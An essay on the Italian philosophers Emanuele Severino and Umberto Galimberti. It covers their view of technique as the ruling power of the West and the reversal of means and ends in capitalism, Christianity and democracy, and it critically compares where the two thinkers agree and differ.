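# Emanuele Severino and Umberto Galimberti on technique as the destiny of the West

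## The two philosophers and what they mean by technique

Emanuele Severino (1929–2020) and Umberto Galimberti (born 1942) are Italian philosophers who hold that technique, in Italian *tecnica*, has become the ruling power of the Western world. Severino argued that capitalism, Christianity, democracy and the other forces that now use technique for their own ends will eventually become means that serve technique. Galimberti, who studied under him, adopted the core of this argument and concluded that technique has replaced man as the subject of history. Both also wrote for large national newspapers. Severino's version rests on the metaphysical doctrine that nothing that exists ever began or will ever end, which few of his newspaper readers can have shared.

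### Severino, from Brescia to Venice

Severino grew up in Brescia. His brother Giuseppe, eight years older, studied under the idealist philosopher Giovanni Gentile at Pisa and died as a soldier on the French front in 1942, according to Tomatis (2020) in *Severino, il nuovo Parmenide che scommetteva sull'eterno*. At the University of Pavia, Severino met Gustavo Bontadini, a Catholic philosopher who thought that modern idealism had reopened the way to classical metaphysics. He wrote his thesis on Martin Heidegger under Bontadini, and it appeared as a book, *Heidegger e la metafisica*, in 1950. Testoni and Goggi (2019), in *Heidegger nel pensiero di Severino*, date the thesis defence to 1948, while Tomatis dates it to 1950. The later date is more likely, because Severino remembered writing the book between 1948 and 1949. He concluded in the book that Heidegger was an ally of metaphysics, by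 which he meant the science of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas.

He soon turned against that science. According to Testoni and Goggi, he first stated his mature thesis, that every being is eternal, in a 1956 essay on Aristotle. The thesis caused a scandal when he published "Ritornare a Parmenide" ("Returning to Parmenides") in 1964. Parmenides, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, had taught that what is cannot not be. By 1964 Severino had been lecturing for ten years at the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in Milan, and his view that nothing can come from nothing is hard to reconcile with a God who creates the world out of nothing.

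Vatican officials raised this point in 1968, and an examination followed at Severino's own request. Leonardo Messinese reconstructs it in a chapter of *Cristianesimo e Emanuele Severino*, edited by Toniolo and Testoni (2021). Three scholars wrote opinions, one in Severino's favour. In a letter of 3 April 1970, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith judged his thought incompatible with certain truths of the Catholic faith, which it listed under seven points. Severino declared that he agreed. Obituaries such as Quotidiano di Ragusa's *Morto Emanuele Severino la notizia dopo i funerali* (2020) put the judgement in 1969.

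He left for Ca' Foscari, the university of Venice, where he helped found the Faculty of Letters and Philosophy and taught until 2001, according to Dialoghi di Pistoia's *Severino*. He later taught at the San Raffaele university in Milan. For decades he also commented on politics, terrorism and bioethics in the *Corriere della Sera*. Mario Capanna, a leader of the 1968 student revolt who had attended Severino's lectures, reviewed a book about this journalism in *Il mio maestro Severino ci ha indicato le rapide in agguato* (Capanna, 2025). He writes that Severino explained in the articles, well in advance, why the Soviet Union would collapse, and traces the forecast to Severino's view that technique prevails over ideologies. Capanna is an admirer writing long after the event, but his review shows what readers took from the articles.

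### Galimberti and his two teachers

Galimberti, from Monza near Milan, entered the Catholic University in 1960. According to Herder's *Umberto Galimberti*, a publisher's biography, he graduated "with" Severino in 1965, which in Italian usage means that Severino supervised his thesis. The thesis was on the philosophical logic of Karl Jaspers, the psychiatrist turned philosopher. While still a student, Galimberti went to Basel on a scholarship and came to know Jaspers, and he later became one of Jaspers's main Italian translators.

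Lanza and Abrahão (2025), in *Umberto Galimberti*, name only Jaspers as Galimberti's teacher and treat Severino as an author he read. They are unreliable on biography, since they also say that Severino graduated in Milan in 1951, took a doctorate in Pavia in 1954 and ended as professor emeritus in Milan, all of which conflicts with the better accounts. *Mario Ruggenini* (Paltrinieri, 2024), a more reliable essay on another member of the circle, counts Galimberti among the closest pupils whom Severino took with him to Venice. Quotidiano di Ragusa also lists him among the pupils who taught in the new faculty. Severino was therefore Galimberti's academic teacher, and then the founder of the school in which Galimberti made his career. Jaspers was a second master, whom Galimberti met abroad and on whom he wrote a thesis under Severino. Being Severino's pupil did not necessarily make him a disciple,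 however. Paltrinieri remarks that Severino did not surround himself with weak imitators and that each of these pupils went his own way.

Galimberti approached technique through psychology. He belongs to the international association of Jungian analysts, writes for *La Repubblica* and has been professor emeritus at Ca' Foscari since 2015. He published *Heidegger, Jaspers e il tramonto dell'Occidente* ("Heidegger, Jaspers and the decline of the West") in 1975 and an introduction to Heidegger in 1986. His main work on technique is *Psiche e techne. L'uomo nell'età della tecnica* ("Psyche and techne: man in the age of technique", 1999), which runs to more than 800 pages in its Portuguese translation. Lanza and Abrahão count almost thirty works by Freud among its sources. The book also shows his debt to Severino, whose *Essenza del nichilismo* ("The Essence of Nihilism", 1972) it quotes on technique.

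### Tecnica, and what Heidegger made of it

Both philosophers build their case on *tecnica* rather than *tecnologia*, the Italian word for technology. *Tecnica* comes from the Greek *techne*, the skill or art of making, and covers the whole apparatus of means together with the rationality, measured by efficiency, that governs their use. A hospital's triage protocol and the rota that keeps its scanner busy belong to technique in this sense as much as the scanner does, but "technology" would suggest only the scanner. In English, "technique" usually means a knack, as in a pianist's technique, but it keeps the attention on means and method. Severino (2012), in *Capitalismo senza futuro*, warned that technique in its authentic sense differs essentially from what the various sciences understand by the word. For Galimberti, as Lanza and Abrahão read him, technique is the form in which modern human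 beings exist, far more than a stock of tangible artefacts.

Severino and Galimberti both start from Heidegger, who in a 1953 lecture on technique rejected the usual view that it is simply a tool for human purposes. He went back to the Greek *techne*, which he understood as a way of "unconcealing", or bringing into view something that would not appear by itself, as a carpenter does with a table. Modern technique unconceals by provocation, forcing nature to yield resources, so that nature appears as stock available on demand. A river appears as water pressure for a power station, and a forest as cubic metres of timber.

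Galimberti keeps this description of nature as stock but rejects Heidegger's late remark that only a god can save us. He calls that hope an illusion because, in his account, technique arose from the decline of God's authority. Severino disagrees with Heidegger more fundamentally. Heidegger had identified nihilism with the forgetting of being, the habit of attending to particular things without ever asking what it means that they are. Severino came to think that nihilism was something other than this forgetting, and that Heidegger himself had altered the meaning of being.

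### The log and the ash

Severino used the term "inhabitants of time" for people who are convinced that everything in the world comes into existence and then ceases to exist. BookBeat's description of *Sul Divenire*, a book on becoming and the law, illustrates this conviction with a log that burns to ash in a fireplace. Almost anyone would say that the log existed and now does not, and that the ash did not exist before.

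Severino's argument against that conviction, which Sangiacomo (2020) sets out in *Emanuele Severino*, starts from the opposition between being and nothing. Whatever is, whether a log, a colour or a memory, is something and therefore not nothing. If the log has become nothing, then there is a time at which this something is nothing. That identifies a being with nothing, which is a contradiction. For Severino, specifying the time does not remove the contradiction, so "the log is nothing at noon" is as contradictory as "the log is nothing". By the same reasoning, the log cannot have been nothing before the tree grew. Since it can neither have been nothing nor become nothing, the log is eternal, and so are the flame, the ash and each passing state of all three.

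Tomatis explains that Severino accepts the ceaseless variety of what appears and denies only that one and the same being comes out of nothing and returns to it. Someone at a fireplace sees a log, then a burning log, then ash. The log has left what Severino called the circle of appearing, the field of what is present to experience. Nobody sees it turn into nothing. The observer adds that conclusion, as a train passenger would by concluding that a village had ceased to exist once the train was past it. Sangiacomo explains that eternal things appear by turns because the circle is finite. This day can appear as the day it is only because past millennia and future ages do not appear along with it.

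Severino's argument depends heavily on the step from "the log no longer exists" to "the log is nothing". A defender of the ordinary view can reply that the first sentence means only that the world at noon contains no log, and does not equate the log with anything. Severino would answer that the sentence is still about the log and describes it as nothing. Whether this answer is convincing depends on whether "being" and "nothing" can be opposed as fixed terms, which Severino's former pupil Mario Ruggenini came to doubt. According to Paltrinieri, Ruggenini objected that Severino presupposed semantic certainties so elementary that they look incontestable, above all the absolute contrast between being and nothing. In later work Severino often stated the error more broadly, as the belief that things become *other* than they are. If the log becomes ash, then at some point the log is ash, which is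 not a log. This version of the contradiction does not need the word "nothing", though the defender of the ordinary view can again reply that the log was one thing and the ash is another.

Testoni and Goggi define "nihilism" in Severino's sense as the conviction that beings are nothing, whereas the word usually means the denial that anything has value. Nobody professes this conviction, but on Severino's reading, whoever believes that the log came from nothing and returns to it already treats the log as something that is nothing in itself and only temporarily has existence. He also called this belief Folly. He first described it as the hidden thread of Western history, but by 2012 he was attributing it to human beings everywhere, from their first appearance on Earth.

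### From becoming to technique

In a conversation recalled in Il Sole 24 Ore (2022), Severino said that Folly is faith in the world's becoming other, and that technique is where it is realised. If things can come into being and pass away, they are in principle available to be made and unmade, and technique is the organised power to do both. This pattern already appears in Plato's *Sophist*, which divides production into a divine craft that makes the things of nature and a human craft. Both lead things from not being to being. In the 1972 passage that Lanza and Abrahão quote, Severino concluded that God and modern technique are two basic expressions of the same metaphysical nihilism.

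Severino argues that technique is more consistent with the belief in becoming than religion is. On his argument, which he found in Nietzsche, Gentile and the poet Leopardi, an eternal being that ruled the world would already contain or fix whatever was to come. The future would then not really arrive out of nothing, and becoming would be an illusion. Anyone who takes becoming as evident must therefore give up the eternal, and with it every divine law or fixed nature that could limit what human beings may make or destroy. Technique fits this belief better because it is the power to make and destroy without such a limit. Ines Testoni, in her introduction to the volume on Christianity, argues more briefly that if anything at all can pass between being and nothing, everything can, and the world needs no first cause. Her argument is weaker than Severino's, because a believer in creation holds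 that things come from nothing *through* a cause.

Yet Severino holds that technique never does what it seems to do. Fire does not destroy the log, and no weapon could destroy anything. As Sangiacomo puts it, the will to power has power only in its dreams. Severino therefore differs from critics who fear technique because of what it can annihilate.

Severino developed the theme over more than thirty years. It is already present in *Essenza del nichilismo*, and the list of books on technique in his 2012 preface opens with *Téchne. Le radici della violenza* ("Techne: the roots of violence", 1979). *La tendenza fondamentale del nostro tempo* ("The fundamental tendency of our time") followed in 1988, *Il declino del capitalismo* ("The decline of capitalism") in 1993 and *Il destino della tecnica* ("The destiny of technique") in 1998, a year before Galimberti's *Psiche e techne*. Some booksellers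 date *Il destino della tecnica* to 1988, but Severino lists it as Rizzoli 1998, and Testoni cites the same edition. In that book he returned to ideas he had presented in 1997 to a government commission on what Italian schools should teach. *Capitalismo senza futuro* ("Capitalism without a future", 2012) places a new central part between pieces mostly from the *Corriere*.

The preface to that last book also explains how the eternity of the log bears on the forecast about technique. Severino pictures a small circle inside an infinitely larger one. The small circle is Folly, which contains the whole development from the age of myth to the rule of technique. The large one is the truth that everything is eternal. His forecast belongs inside the small circle because it concerns what people who believe in becoming are bound to end up wanting. He does not offer it as a scientific prediction or as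 advice. A reader who rejects the eternity of the log therefore still has to answer the argument about technique, since its only starting premise is the belief in becoming, which the reader already holds.

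## Why the means becomes the end: capitalism, Christianity and democracy

Severino's forecast about technique starts from the conflict between capitalists, churches, democratic governments and communist parties. Each wants a society built around its own end, but only one end can be supreme. The sociologist Max Weber had already held that values are in irreconcilable conflict. As Antonello (2023) explains in *Abitare il tempo della tecnica*, a thesis on Heidegger and Severino, Weber thought that scientific reason can determine the best means to an end but not which end to choose. If argument cannot settle the conflict, it will be settled by power, which now comes from technique.

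The rest of the argument runs like this:

1. Each force of the tradition needs technique to prevail over its rivals.
2. Whoever limits the growth of technique for the sake of an end becomes weaker than rivals who accept no such limit.
3. To avoid defeat, each force must therefore put the growth of technique before its own end.
4. An action with a different end is a different action.
5. A force that puts the growth of technique first has therefore ceased to be what it was, and now serves technique as a means.

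The claim about actions is fairly ordinary, though it sounds odd. Suppose monks brew beer to pay for a life of prayer, and over the years they start to set the hours of prayer by the needs of the brewery. They still brew and pray, but what they are doing has changed, because its main purpose is now to run the brewery.

Severino put the conclusion in general terms in *Il destino della tecnica*, in a passage that Tarquini quotes in an essay comparing him with the philosopher Günther Anders. Economic, political, ethical and religious forces each aim at a specific end that excludes the others. Technique aims only at an unlimited increase in the capacity to achieve ends (Galimberti denies that it has even this aim). Because the forces conflict, they inevitably give up their ends little by little.

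Magris (2014), in *La questione della tecnica*, a thesis on Severino and Peter Sloterdijk, reports a further reason he gave: means wear out in use, so people who depend on them have to keep renewing them, and the renewal replaces the original end. Taken alone, this argument is weak. A farmer who sharpens a scythe every morning does not end up mowing for the sake of the scythe, and technical knowledge does not wear out with use at all. Equipment mostly becomes useless because somebody else has built something better, so the argument again depends on rivalry.

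According to Magris, Severino derives this rivalry from the belief in becoming, reasoning that if a thing can become something else, it must be at odds both with what it has been and with whatever will replace it. The derivation is strained, and readers don't need it to accept that rivalry exists, since anyone can observe that states, companies and religions compete. But Severino needs it to call the reversal *inevitable*, because if rivalry is only a fact about history so far, people might find a way to end it.

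The Cold War was Severino's model case. He argued that socialist ends limited the development of the apparatus more than capitalist ends did. Soviet leaders could keep those limits and fall behind, or loosen them and give up what made their system socialist. In 1988, in *La tendenza fondamentale del nostro tempo*, he wrote that in both blocs the "ideological" organisation of life was giving way to a scientific and technological one. The Soviet Union broke up three years later. His forecast was good, but the case fits the second step of his argument less neatly than it seems to. Soviet governments spent heavily on rockets and reactors and hardly meant to restrain technique. Central planning and censorship held it back as a side effect, so the case fits only if "limiting technique" includes hindrances that nobody chose for the sake of an end.

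### Capitalism

In an interview with Vercesi (2018) for the *Corriere della Sera*, Severino said that people wrongly equate capitalism with technique. Capitalism aims at the unlimited growth of private profit, and technique at the unlimited growth of power. Profit and power usually grow together, but Severino looks for cases where they don't, and Magris reports two from *Capitalismo senza futuro*.

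Severino argues that companies can sell goods at a profit only while the goods are scarce, and technique could make many of them abundant. Capitalists must therefore hold technique back at that point, which weakens them against any power that does not. Recorded music is a rough example. Anyone can copy a song at almost no cost, so record companies use copyright law and locks on files to keep it scarce enough to sell. Still, a company usually gains by producing more cheaply than its competitors, and when one good becomes abundant, investors move to another. Severino's argument holds only if scarcity disappears more or less everywhere, and some goods, such as well-placed land, will stay scarce whatever machines can do.

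Capitalists also damage the earth in pursuing profit, destroying the natural basis on which their profits depend. To survive they must protect it, and only technique can give them the means. But production to protect the earth is no longer production for profit, so capitalism either destroys itself or takes on another end and becomes something else.

This argument shows that profit is constrained, but not yet that it has been replaced as the end. A shipping company that fits cleaner engines because the law requires it has changed its means and kept its end. The claim that a new end makes a new action applies only once protection overrides profit whenever the two conflict. That could happen in an emergency, and Severino may be right that one is coming.

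In the preface to *Capitalismo senza futuro*, Severino defines the decline (*tramonto*) of a force as the destruction of its will to be the supreme end of some or all peoples. In most cases the force then becomes a means. Private profit and the kinds of business that go with it may therefore survive capitalism's decline, but the will, often unspoken, to make profit the end of a whole society disappears. The Swedish monarchy is a fair comparison. Nobody governs Sweden for the glory of the crown, but the king still has his palace and the state uses him for ceremonies.

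Under this definition, full shops and rising dividends do not refute the forecast, but the forecast also becomes harder to confirm. The best tests are cases where profit and power conflict. In an interview during the Iraq war, quoted by Fondazione Bassetti, Severino said that the primary forms of the will to power were already tending to use capitalism for their own ends. A government does something like this when it forbids its aircraft makers to sell to a hostile state. But the government is protecting its own power, so Severino still has to show that the state serves technique.

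### Christianity

Severino's *Pensieri sul cristianesimo* (1995), which Fantinel reviews, attacks the belief that the Church can be allied with capitalism and democracy. The Church asks business to make profits in order to promote solidarity, but capitalists use solidarity, where it helps, to make profits, so they would have to stop being capitalists to obey the Church. Severino thinks the Church makes this request because it regards capitalism as morally neutral, a set of techniques that anyone can put to good use.

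Severino finds the same conflict between the Church and the democratic state. A later version of his argument, which Magris quotes from *La potenza dell'errare* (2013), discusses Jesus's saying that we should give to Caesar what is Caesar's and to God what is God's. Severino argues that Jesus would have to forbid Caesar to make laws against God. Jesus would also have to forbid neutral laws, which leave citizens free to live against God, because granting that freedom is itself a way of being against God. In his view, the laws of the state must therefore be Christian, so the saying places the state's sphere within God's instead of separating the two.

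Catholics have an answer to the second step. The Second Vatican Council declared in 1965 that nobody should force a person's conscience in religious matters, so a state can leave people free to do what the Church condemns without approving of it. Severino replies that bishops who tell the faithful to respect democratic rules must also accept as legitimate a state that permits abortion and euthanasia, against what they hold to be the truth. This is a real tension, but many believers live with it, and it does not amount to a contradiction.

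Severino's argument about technique relies on the fact that Christians put moral limits on the use of power. For example, a Catholic hospital might refuse to offer in vitro fertilisation in a town where another clinic offers it. The hospital could keep its rule and lose patients, or drop the rule and survive as a hospital like any other. Severino expects the Church to face this choice everywhere, because it too needs technique to maintain its position. He also thinks that believers are badly placed to resist. A believer whose faith moves mountains and an engineer whose machine moves them both assume that mountains can be moved, but only the believer also has an eternal truth to protect, salvation in Christ. Severino therefore thinks technique is destined to overwhelm Christianity.

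He extended the forecast to Islam. In the interview with Vercesi, he recalled telling an audience of ayatollahs in Tehran that capitalism and technology would devour their religion too. They congratulated him afterwards, but he was not sure the interpreter had passed on his remark.

### Democracy

In *Democrazia, tecnica, capitalismo*, Severino (2009) describes democracy as being reduced to a means of capitalism, and capitalism to a means of technique. In *Il tramonto della politica* (2017), he explains the first step by arguing that governments have left the running of society to the economy and only keep the market working. Capitalism must then exploit technique to the full to defeat its other enemies and, in Severino's view, ends up serving technique.

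Severino saw the same pattern in communications. Parties and companies extend the computer network to reach each person directly, because individuals resist less than groups do. He called this "electronic democracy". At first it favours capitalism, which uses it best. But everyone who competes for attention on the network also enlarges it, whatever their message. He took this to be the deeper meaning of Marshall McLuhan's phrase "the medium is the message".

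In 2018 he went further and told Vercesi that technique would *kill* democracy, beginning with weak states such as Italy and later reaching the United States, Russia and China. The Americans would eventually prevail, though as the chief managers of technological power and no longer as a nation. "Kill" is a stronger word than his own definition of decline supports. If decline means demotion, people may go on voting for centuries while their votes decide less and less. He does not show that technique requires the end of elections, and a government that citizens can remove may well run a complicated apparatus better than one they cannot.

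### Why philosophy has to remove the limits

Rivalry gives people a motive for dropping their limits, but Severino does not think this motive is enough. According to Magris, he held that even a fully developed apparatus would not complete the reversal of means and end as long as people believed in an eternal truth. A martyr, for example, keeps to God's law knowing that it means defeat. If that law is true, the martyr is right, and those who won by breaking it have gained nothing that lasts.

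Technique therefore becomes unstoppable only when someone has shown that no such law can exist. Severino credits this to the argument from becoming that he found in Leopardi, Nietzsche and Gentile, whom he called the "underground" of contemporary philosophy. In *Conversazione con Emanuele Severino*, a talk with him published by three students, Oliani, Cortesi and Vigiani, he complained that philosophers on the surface dismiss the tradition without facing its strength. These three thinkers claim to prove that there is no final truth except becoming itself, while a relativist merely holds the opinion that there are no final truths. Severino extended the proof well beyond God, connecting it with the fall of the absolute state, natural law and the idea of a natural economic order, and with the end of the rule that artists must imitate models found in nature.

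This is why he told the *Gazzetta di Parma* that technique, properly understood, is an alliance between technological thinking and contemporary philosophy. Philosophers remove the reason for not using the power that engineers supply.

But the proof, if it works, removes only *eternal* limits. Drivers who don't think the highway code is eternal still stop at red lights, because they fear a collision or a fine and expect others to stop too. Severino could say that such a limit gives way as soon as somebody is strong enough to break it, since nothing makes it true. It can give way, but whether it will depends on what happens to those who break it, which Leopardi and Gentile do not address. It is also doubtful that the underground has had much influence. Few of the people who run armies or laboratories have read Gentile, and the ordinary loss of religious faith may have done most to weaken belief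 in eternal limits, without any proof.

### What Galimberti takes over

In *Man in the Age of Technics*, Galimberti names Severino as a source for the reversal of means and end. He also draws on Hegel's idea that a change in quantity can become a change in quality, as when water warms degree by degree until it turns to steam. Galimberti argues that technique likewise grew for centuries without changing its place in human life. Around 1600, in Francis Bacon's time, technical means were too few to meet people's needs, so people chose an end first and then looked for the means. Once technique can serve any end, people start with the available means and learn from them which ends they can pursue.

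The comparison with money comes from Marx. Money begins as a means of producing goods and satisfying needs. When people can get goods only through money, getting money becomes the end, and they sacrifice even the goods and the needs to it. Galimberti reports Severino's argument that if people cannot reach any end without technical means, obtaining those means becomes the true end, to which everything else is subordinate.

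That summary leaves out rivalry. Galimberti argues from the fact that people need technique for everything, whereas Severino's main argument is that they need it against one another. This difference determines how well each version stands up to criticism, though the two still agree on a good deal.

Severino and Galimberti both deny that technique is neutral. Galimberti calls its neutrality a fable because technique is the environment that people live in and that forms their habits, rather than something they pick up and put down. Severino argues that technique has an end of its own, which competes with the ends of its users. The two also describe nearly the same chain of dependence in politics. Plato had made politics the highest technique, which assigned all the others their purposes. Galimberti says that politicians today decide only within what the financial apparatus permits, and that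 finance in turn depends on the technical apparatus. Politicians take an active part only where technique is not yet in charge or still has gaps.

Both also imply that Marx's remedy comes too late. In his 2012 preface, Severino rules out any economic cure for the present crisis, "capitalist or not", and counts real socialism among the forces that have already declined. Workers who took over the factories would still have rivals, and would need the power of the factories to hold those rivals off. Galimberti borrows from Marx, but his premises lead to the same conclusion. People could reach a classless society, like any other end, only through the apparatus, so a change of owners would not put them back in command of it.

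Severino expects technique to defeat religion, and Galimberti thinks technique has done away with the conception of time in which religion made sense. Believers see history as moving towards a final fulfilment of what God announced at the beginning. In technical planning, people consider only the means they already have and how to use them next. Someone who thinks within this short span of time can still pray, but is unlikely to find in religion a reason to stop an experiment.

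### Does the conclusion follow?

Galimberti argues that technique becomes the highest end because people need it for every end. Taken by itself, this argument fails, because something can be necessary for every end without being the highest one. People need air for everything they do, from prayer to banking, but nobody concludes that air is the supreme end of human life. His comparison with money does not fix the argument, because money differs from air in that people compete for it. A merchant who stops accumulating may lose the business to one who goes on. Air would be more like technique if it were scarce and those who had the most could deprive the rest of it.

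The argument therefore depends on rivalry. Suppose two neighbouring states each start with 100 units of technical capacity. One is devout, rests one day in seven and forbids certain lines of research, and its capacity grows by 2 per cent a year. The other accepts no such limits and grows by 4 per cent. After 36 years the devout state has about 204 units and its neighbour about 410. If the neighbour is hostile, the devout state can keep its limits and risk conquest, or abandon them and compete. Severino would say that it loses its end in both cases, because either a conqueror takes that end away or the state itself gives it up.

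The trap is real, but only under certain conditions. Weakness is fatal to a state only if a stronger one can use its lead to conquer it, and a small state that can do enough damage to deter an attack may be safe with half its neighbour's capacity. Competing also doesn't always change a state's supreme end. Suppose the devout state gives up its day of rest and builds what it needs, but would restore the day of rest tomorrow if its neighbour disarmed. It puts growth first in its budget, but still pursues growth for the sake of something else. Severino's best answer is that the neighbour will never disarm, and that an end people postpone forever no longer guides anything they do. That is a serious answer, but it depends entirely on the rivalry being permanent.

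If the two states sign a binding agreement that holds both to 2 per cent, each has about 204 units after 36 years. The devout state has kept its day of rest and is no weaker, relative to its neighbour, than when it started. Limiting technique weakens a state relative to its rivals only if they do not accept the same limit. Such an agreement is hard to secure and enforce. Each side gains by cheating if the other complies, a third state may refuse to sign, and inspectors need instruments good enough to find what a cheat has hidden. But rivals can share a limit for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to one on a class of missile in 1987, with inspections of each other's sites, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

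According to Magris, Severino argues in *La potenza dell'errare* that anything that succeeded in using technique as its means would itself be the true technique, because it would be more powerful. By that argument, an inspectorate strong enough to hold both states to 2 per cent would count as technique. But this makes the forecast true by definition. Severino had identified technique by its aim, the unlimited growth of power, and an inspectorate that exists to cap that growth has the opposite aim.

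His own forecast raises a related difficulty. If the managers of American technological power one day prevail over everyone else, they will have no rival to fear and could slow the growth of technique without becoming weaker than anyone.

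## Where Galimberti departs from Severino: origin, aim, destiny and response

Galimberti's main argument, unlike Severino's, does not depend on rivalry. He holds that even managers with no rivals left could not slow technique down, because they would be working for the apparatus like everyone else.

### Technique as environment and subject

Galimberti describes the ancient city as an enclave in nature. People practised their techniques inside its walls, but nature's laws governed life as a whole, so Prometheus, in Aeschylus's play, could call technique "far weaker than necessity". The modern city has spread to the ends of the earth, and nature survives inside it as a fenced plot. Nobody can give up the power grid, the payment system and the timetable all at once, the way a carpenter can put down a hammer. In *Psiche e Techne*, Galimberti therefore asks what technique can do with us, rather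 than what we can do with it.

Galimberti answers that technique makes man its functionary, responsible for carrying out a procedure correctly but not for its purpose. In an interview with the Brazilian magazine IHU On-Line (2014), he gave the example of a man who makes landmines in an Italian factory. We call him a worker, not a criminal, and a good worker if the mines are well made. He would take a better-paid job elsewhere if offered one. Galimberti said that even Barack Obama, then president, could not decide anything and merely represented a set of technical interests.

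That makes technique the subject of history, though it is unclear in what sense. In the same interview Galimberti insisted that technique is not an entity but a kind of rationality, aimed at getting the greatest results with the least means. A kind of rationality cannot act by itself. He probably means that events depend on what the apparatus requires, so replacing the people in charge would change little. This is often true of airports and tax offices, but much less true of the Iraq war, which he also mentions, since another American president might well not have invaded.

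Galimberti also calls technique *absolute*, from the Latin *solutus ab*, "released from", meaning free of every limit and purpose outside itself. People once thought of nature this way, then God, and he now applies the description to the apparatus. Within it, a thing has value only if it is good for something else, which must itself be good for something further. Even meaning is valued for its use. If people live better when they believe their lives have a meaning, someone will supply one. A company that offers meditation classes because calm employees make fewer mistakes is doing roughly what he describes.

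Marx called the worker's condition under capitalism *alienation* because the worker's own activity becomes foreign to him and belongs to another man. Galimberti thinks the word no longer fits. Alienation presupposes a conflict between the worker's will and the owner's, but both now obey the same requirements. It also presupposes that the worker can imagine another way of living. Unable to imagine one, people now identify with their function and find no other identity in themselves. Lanza and Abrahão quote his comparison with earlier bondage. The Roman slave was bound to an owner and the wage earner to a capitalist, but people today are bound to the works of their own minds and hands, and these chains seem natural to them.

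His own account of freedom contradicts this. He grants that technical societies offer people far more choices than earlier societies did, and he describes a "functional schizophrenia" whenever people's function conflicts with what they want to be as whole persons. A nurse who has six minutes for each patient and goes home ashamed has not identified with her function. She can imagine another way of nursing, and "alienation" describes her condition rather well.

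He is more convincing about control. He argues that no person or group can master the whole apparatus, perhaps because its experts are specialised. He told IHU On-Line that his mobile phone contained more human intelligence than he could command. By early 2024 he was also speaking publicly about artificial intelligence, according to a reader's letter replying to him in VareseNews (Pippione, 2024), but his argument about control is older and does not depend on AI.

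### Belief or biology

Severino explains the rise of technique by a belief about being, while Galimberti begins with the human body. He follows the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, who described man as a deficient creature. Instinct gives other animals a stable world, but humans have too little of it to survive that way, so they must plan and act. By keeping the procedures that work, they achieve through culture the stability that animals have by nature. On this account, technique arose as a "remedy" for a "biological insufficiency", and Galimberti calls it the essence of man. Heos.it's *L'uomo nell'età della tecnica* (2024), a notice of one of his short books, extends the explanation to education, laws and politics, which people also invented to make up for what they lack.

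Gehlen's contrast is too sharp, since newborn babies suck and grasp without being taught and chimpanzees learn from one another how to use tools. The larger difficulty is that biological need explains why people everywhere have techniques, but not why some set out to dominate nature. For that, Galimberti turns to the Bible. In Genesis, God gives Adam dominion over the earth and its animals, whereas Plato warned man not to think the world was made for him and told him to fit himself into it. Galimberti said in 2014 that the biblical culture of dominion had defeated the Greek one and given science and technique their impulse. He counts even Western atheists as Christians in this sense.

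This almost reverses Severino's account. For Severino, the Greeks gave the West the idea that things pass between being and nothing, and Plato's *Sophist* already describes all production in those terms. For Galimberti, the Greeks represent an alternative that lost out. Yet the two explanations are compatible, because people could believe that things come into being and pass away and still respect nature. The belief Severino describes would explain why they thought the world could be remade, and Galimberti's reading of Genesis would explain why they thought they were entitled to remake it. Galimberti later stressed what the two cultures share. According to *Umberto Galimberti, L’etica del viandante*, Blečić's review of his 2023 book, he finds in both a pursuit of order and stability.

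Neither man fully explains why technique should be the destiny of the *West*. In 2012 Severino said that all human beings have believed in becoming since they first appeared, so the belief alone cannot explain why the West built the apparatus. By "the West" he means roughly the heirs of Greek philosophy, and he includes Islam because the Arab world reconnected medieval Europe with Greek culture. He suggests an answer when he says that the belief reaches its most rigorous, powerful and coherent form in the age of technique, which would make this rigour the distinctively Western element. Galimberti has a similar problem, because the whole species lacks instincts, and the Chinese developed printing and gunpowder without the influence of Genesis.

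Severino traces technique to a mistaken belief, whereas Galimberti traces it to people's lack of instincts. People can in principle recognise the belief as mistaken, but they cannot acquire the missing instincts, so Galimberti's account leaves no room for a human life without technique.

### Does technique have an aim?

Severino says that technique has a "specific aim", the "indefinite increase of power". Galimberti says that it has no purpose, promises no salvation and reveals no truth: "Technique works." He told IHU On-Line that a scientist may study one amino acid for twenty years without being able to name a goal. Any benefit to humanity is a result of the work, not its aim. Nobody planned human cloning, he said, but people saw that it was possible.

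This is too general as a description of research. The physicists at Los Alamos knew they were building a bomb, and many laboratories set out to cure a particular disease. Galimberti could reply that each of these goals soon becomes a means to something else, but he would still have to admit that people set them.

He himself also comes close to saying that technique has an aim. He writes that the universe of means has nothing in view except "the perfecting and strengthening of its own instrumentation", and in 2014 he said that technique wants itself and its own development. Much of his disagreement with Severino is therefore about the word "end", which can mean a direction in which something keeps moving or a reason that answers the question "why?". Severino claims that technique has a direction. Galimberti mainly denies that it offers a reason, since having more power does not tell anyone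 what to use it for. Severino could agree, because the capacity he describes is for achieving ends of any kind.

But the two positions also differ in substance. Severino argues that a company which puts the growth of power before profit has taken on a new end and become something else. If technique had no end, the company would have no new end to take on. The two definitions also lead to different conclusions about a world economy that stopped growing but ran without waste. Technique would have lost its aim by Severino's definition, but by Galimberti's it could still rule, because people would go on judging everything by efficiency.

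The same applies to inspectors who enforce a treaty limiting the growth of technical capacity. They work against technique as Severino defines it, but Galimberti could describe them as functionaries following a protocol. His version is therefore harder to escape, but also harder to test, because almost any well-run institution would count as evidence for it.

Galimberti and Severino are closer on why technique keeps growing. Galimberti said in 2014 that people fear technique but desire it, because they need it to reach their goals. His example was the Soviet Union, which in 1960 equalled or slightly surpassed American technique and had already launched Sputnik. By 1989 it had fallen far behind, and communism collapsed. He denied that hunger or the lack of freedom had been decisive. His explanation includes the rivalry from Severino's argument that he had left out of his summary in *Psiche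 e techne*.

### Nihilism and the power to destroy

For Severino, nihilism is an error about being, the conviction that things are in the end nothing. Galimberti starts from Nietzsche's definition, in which there is no goal, no answer to the question "why?", and values lose their worth. He thinks the missing goal is what matters, not the loss of values, which he told IHU On-Line are only "social coefficients" by which populations try to live as well as they can. He also stresses that technique gives people the means to end the existence of man and the world, whereas earlier nihilist philosophers could only foresee nothingness.

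Galimberti takes his account of why people tolerate this danger from Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb. People can now produce far more than they can imagine, and they cannot feel much about what they cannot imagine. We can be moved by the death of one neighbour and feel nothing at a figure for the deaths in a nuclear war. Galimberti calls this emotional illiteracy. Anders also described a "Promethean shame", which Tarquini's essay *La tecnica e il destino dell'uomo* connects with people making instruments that outperform them.

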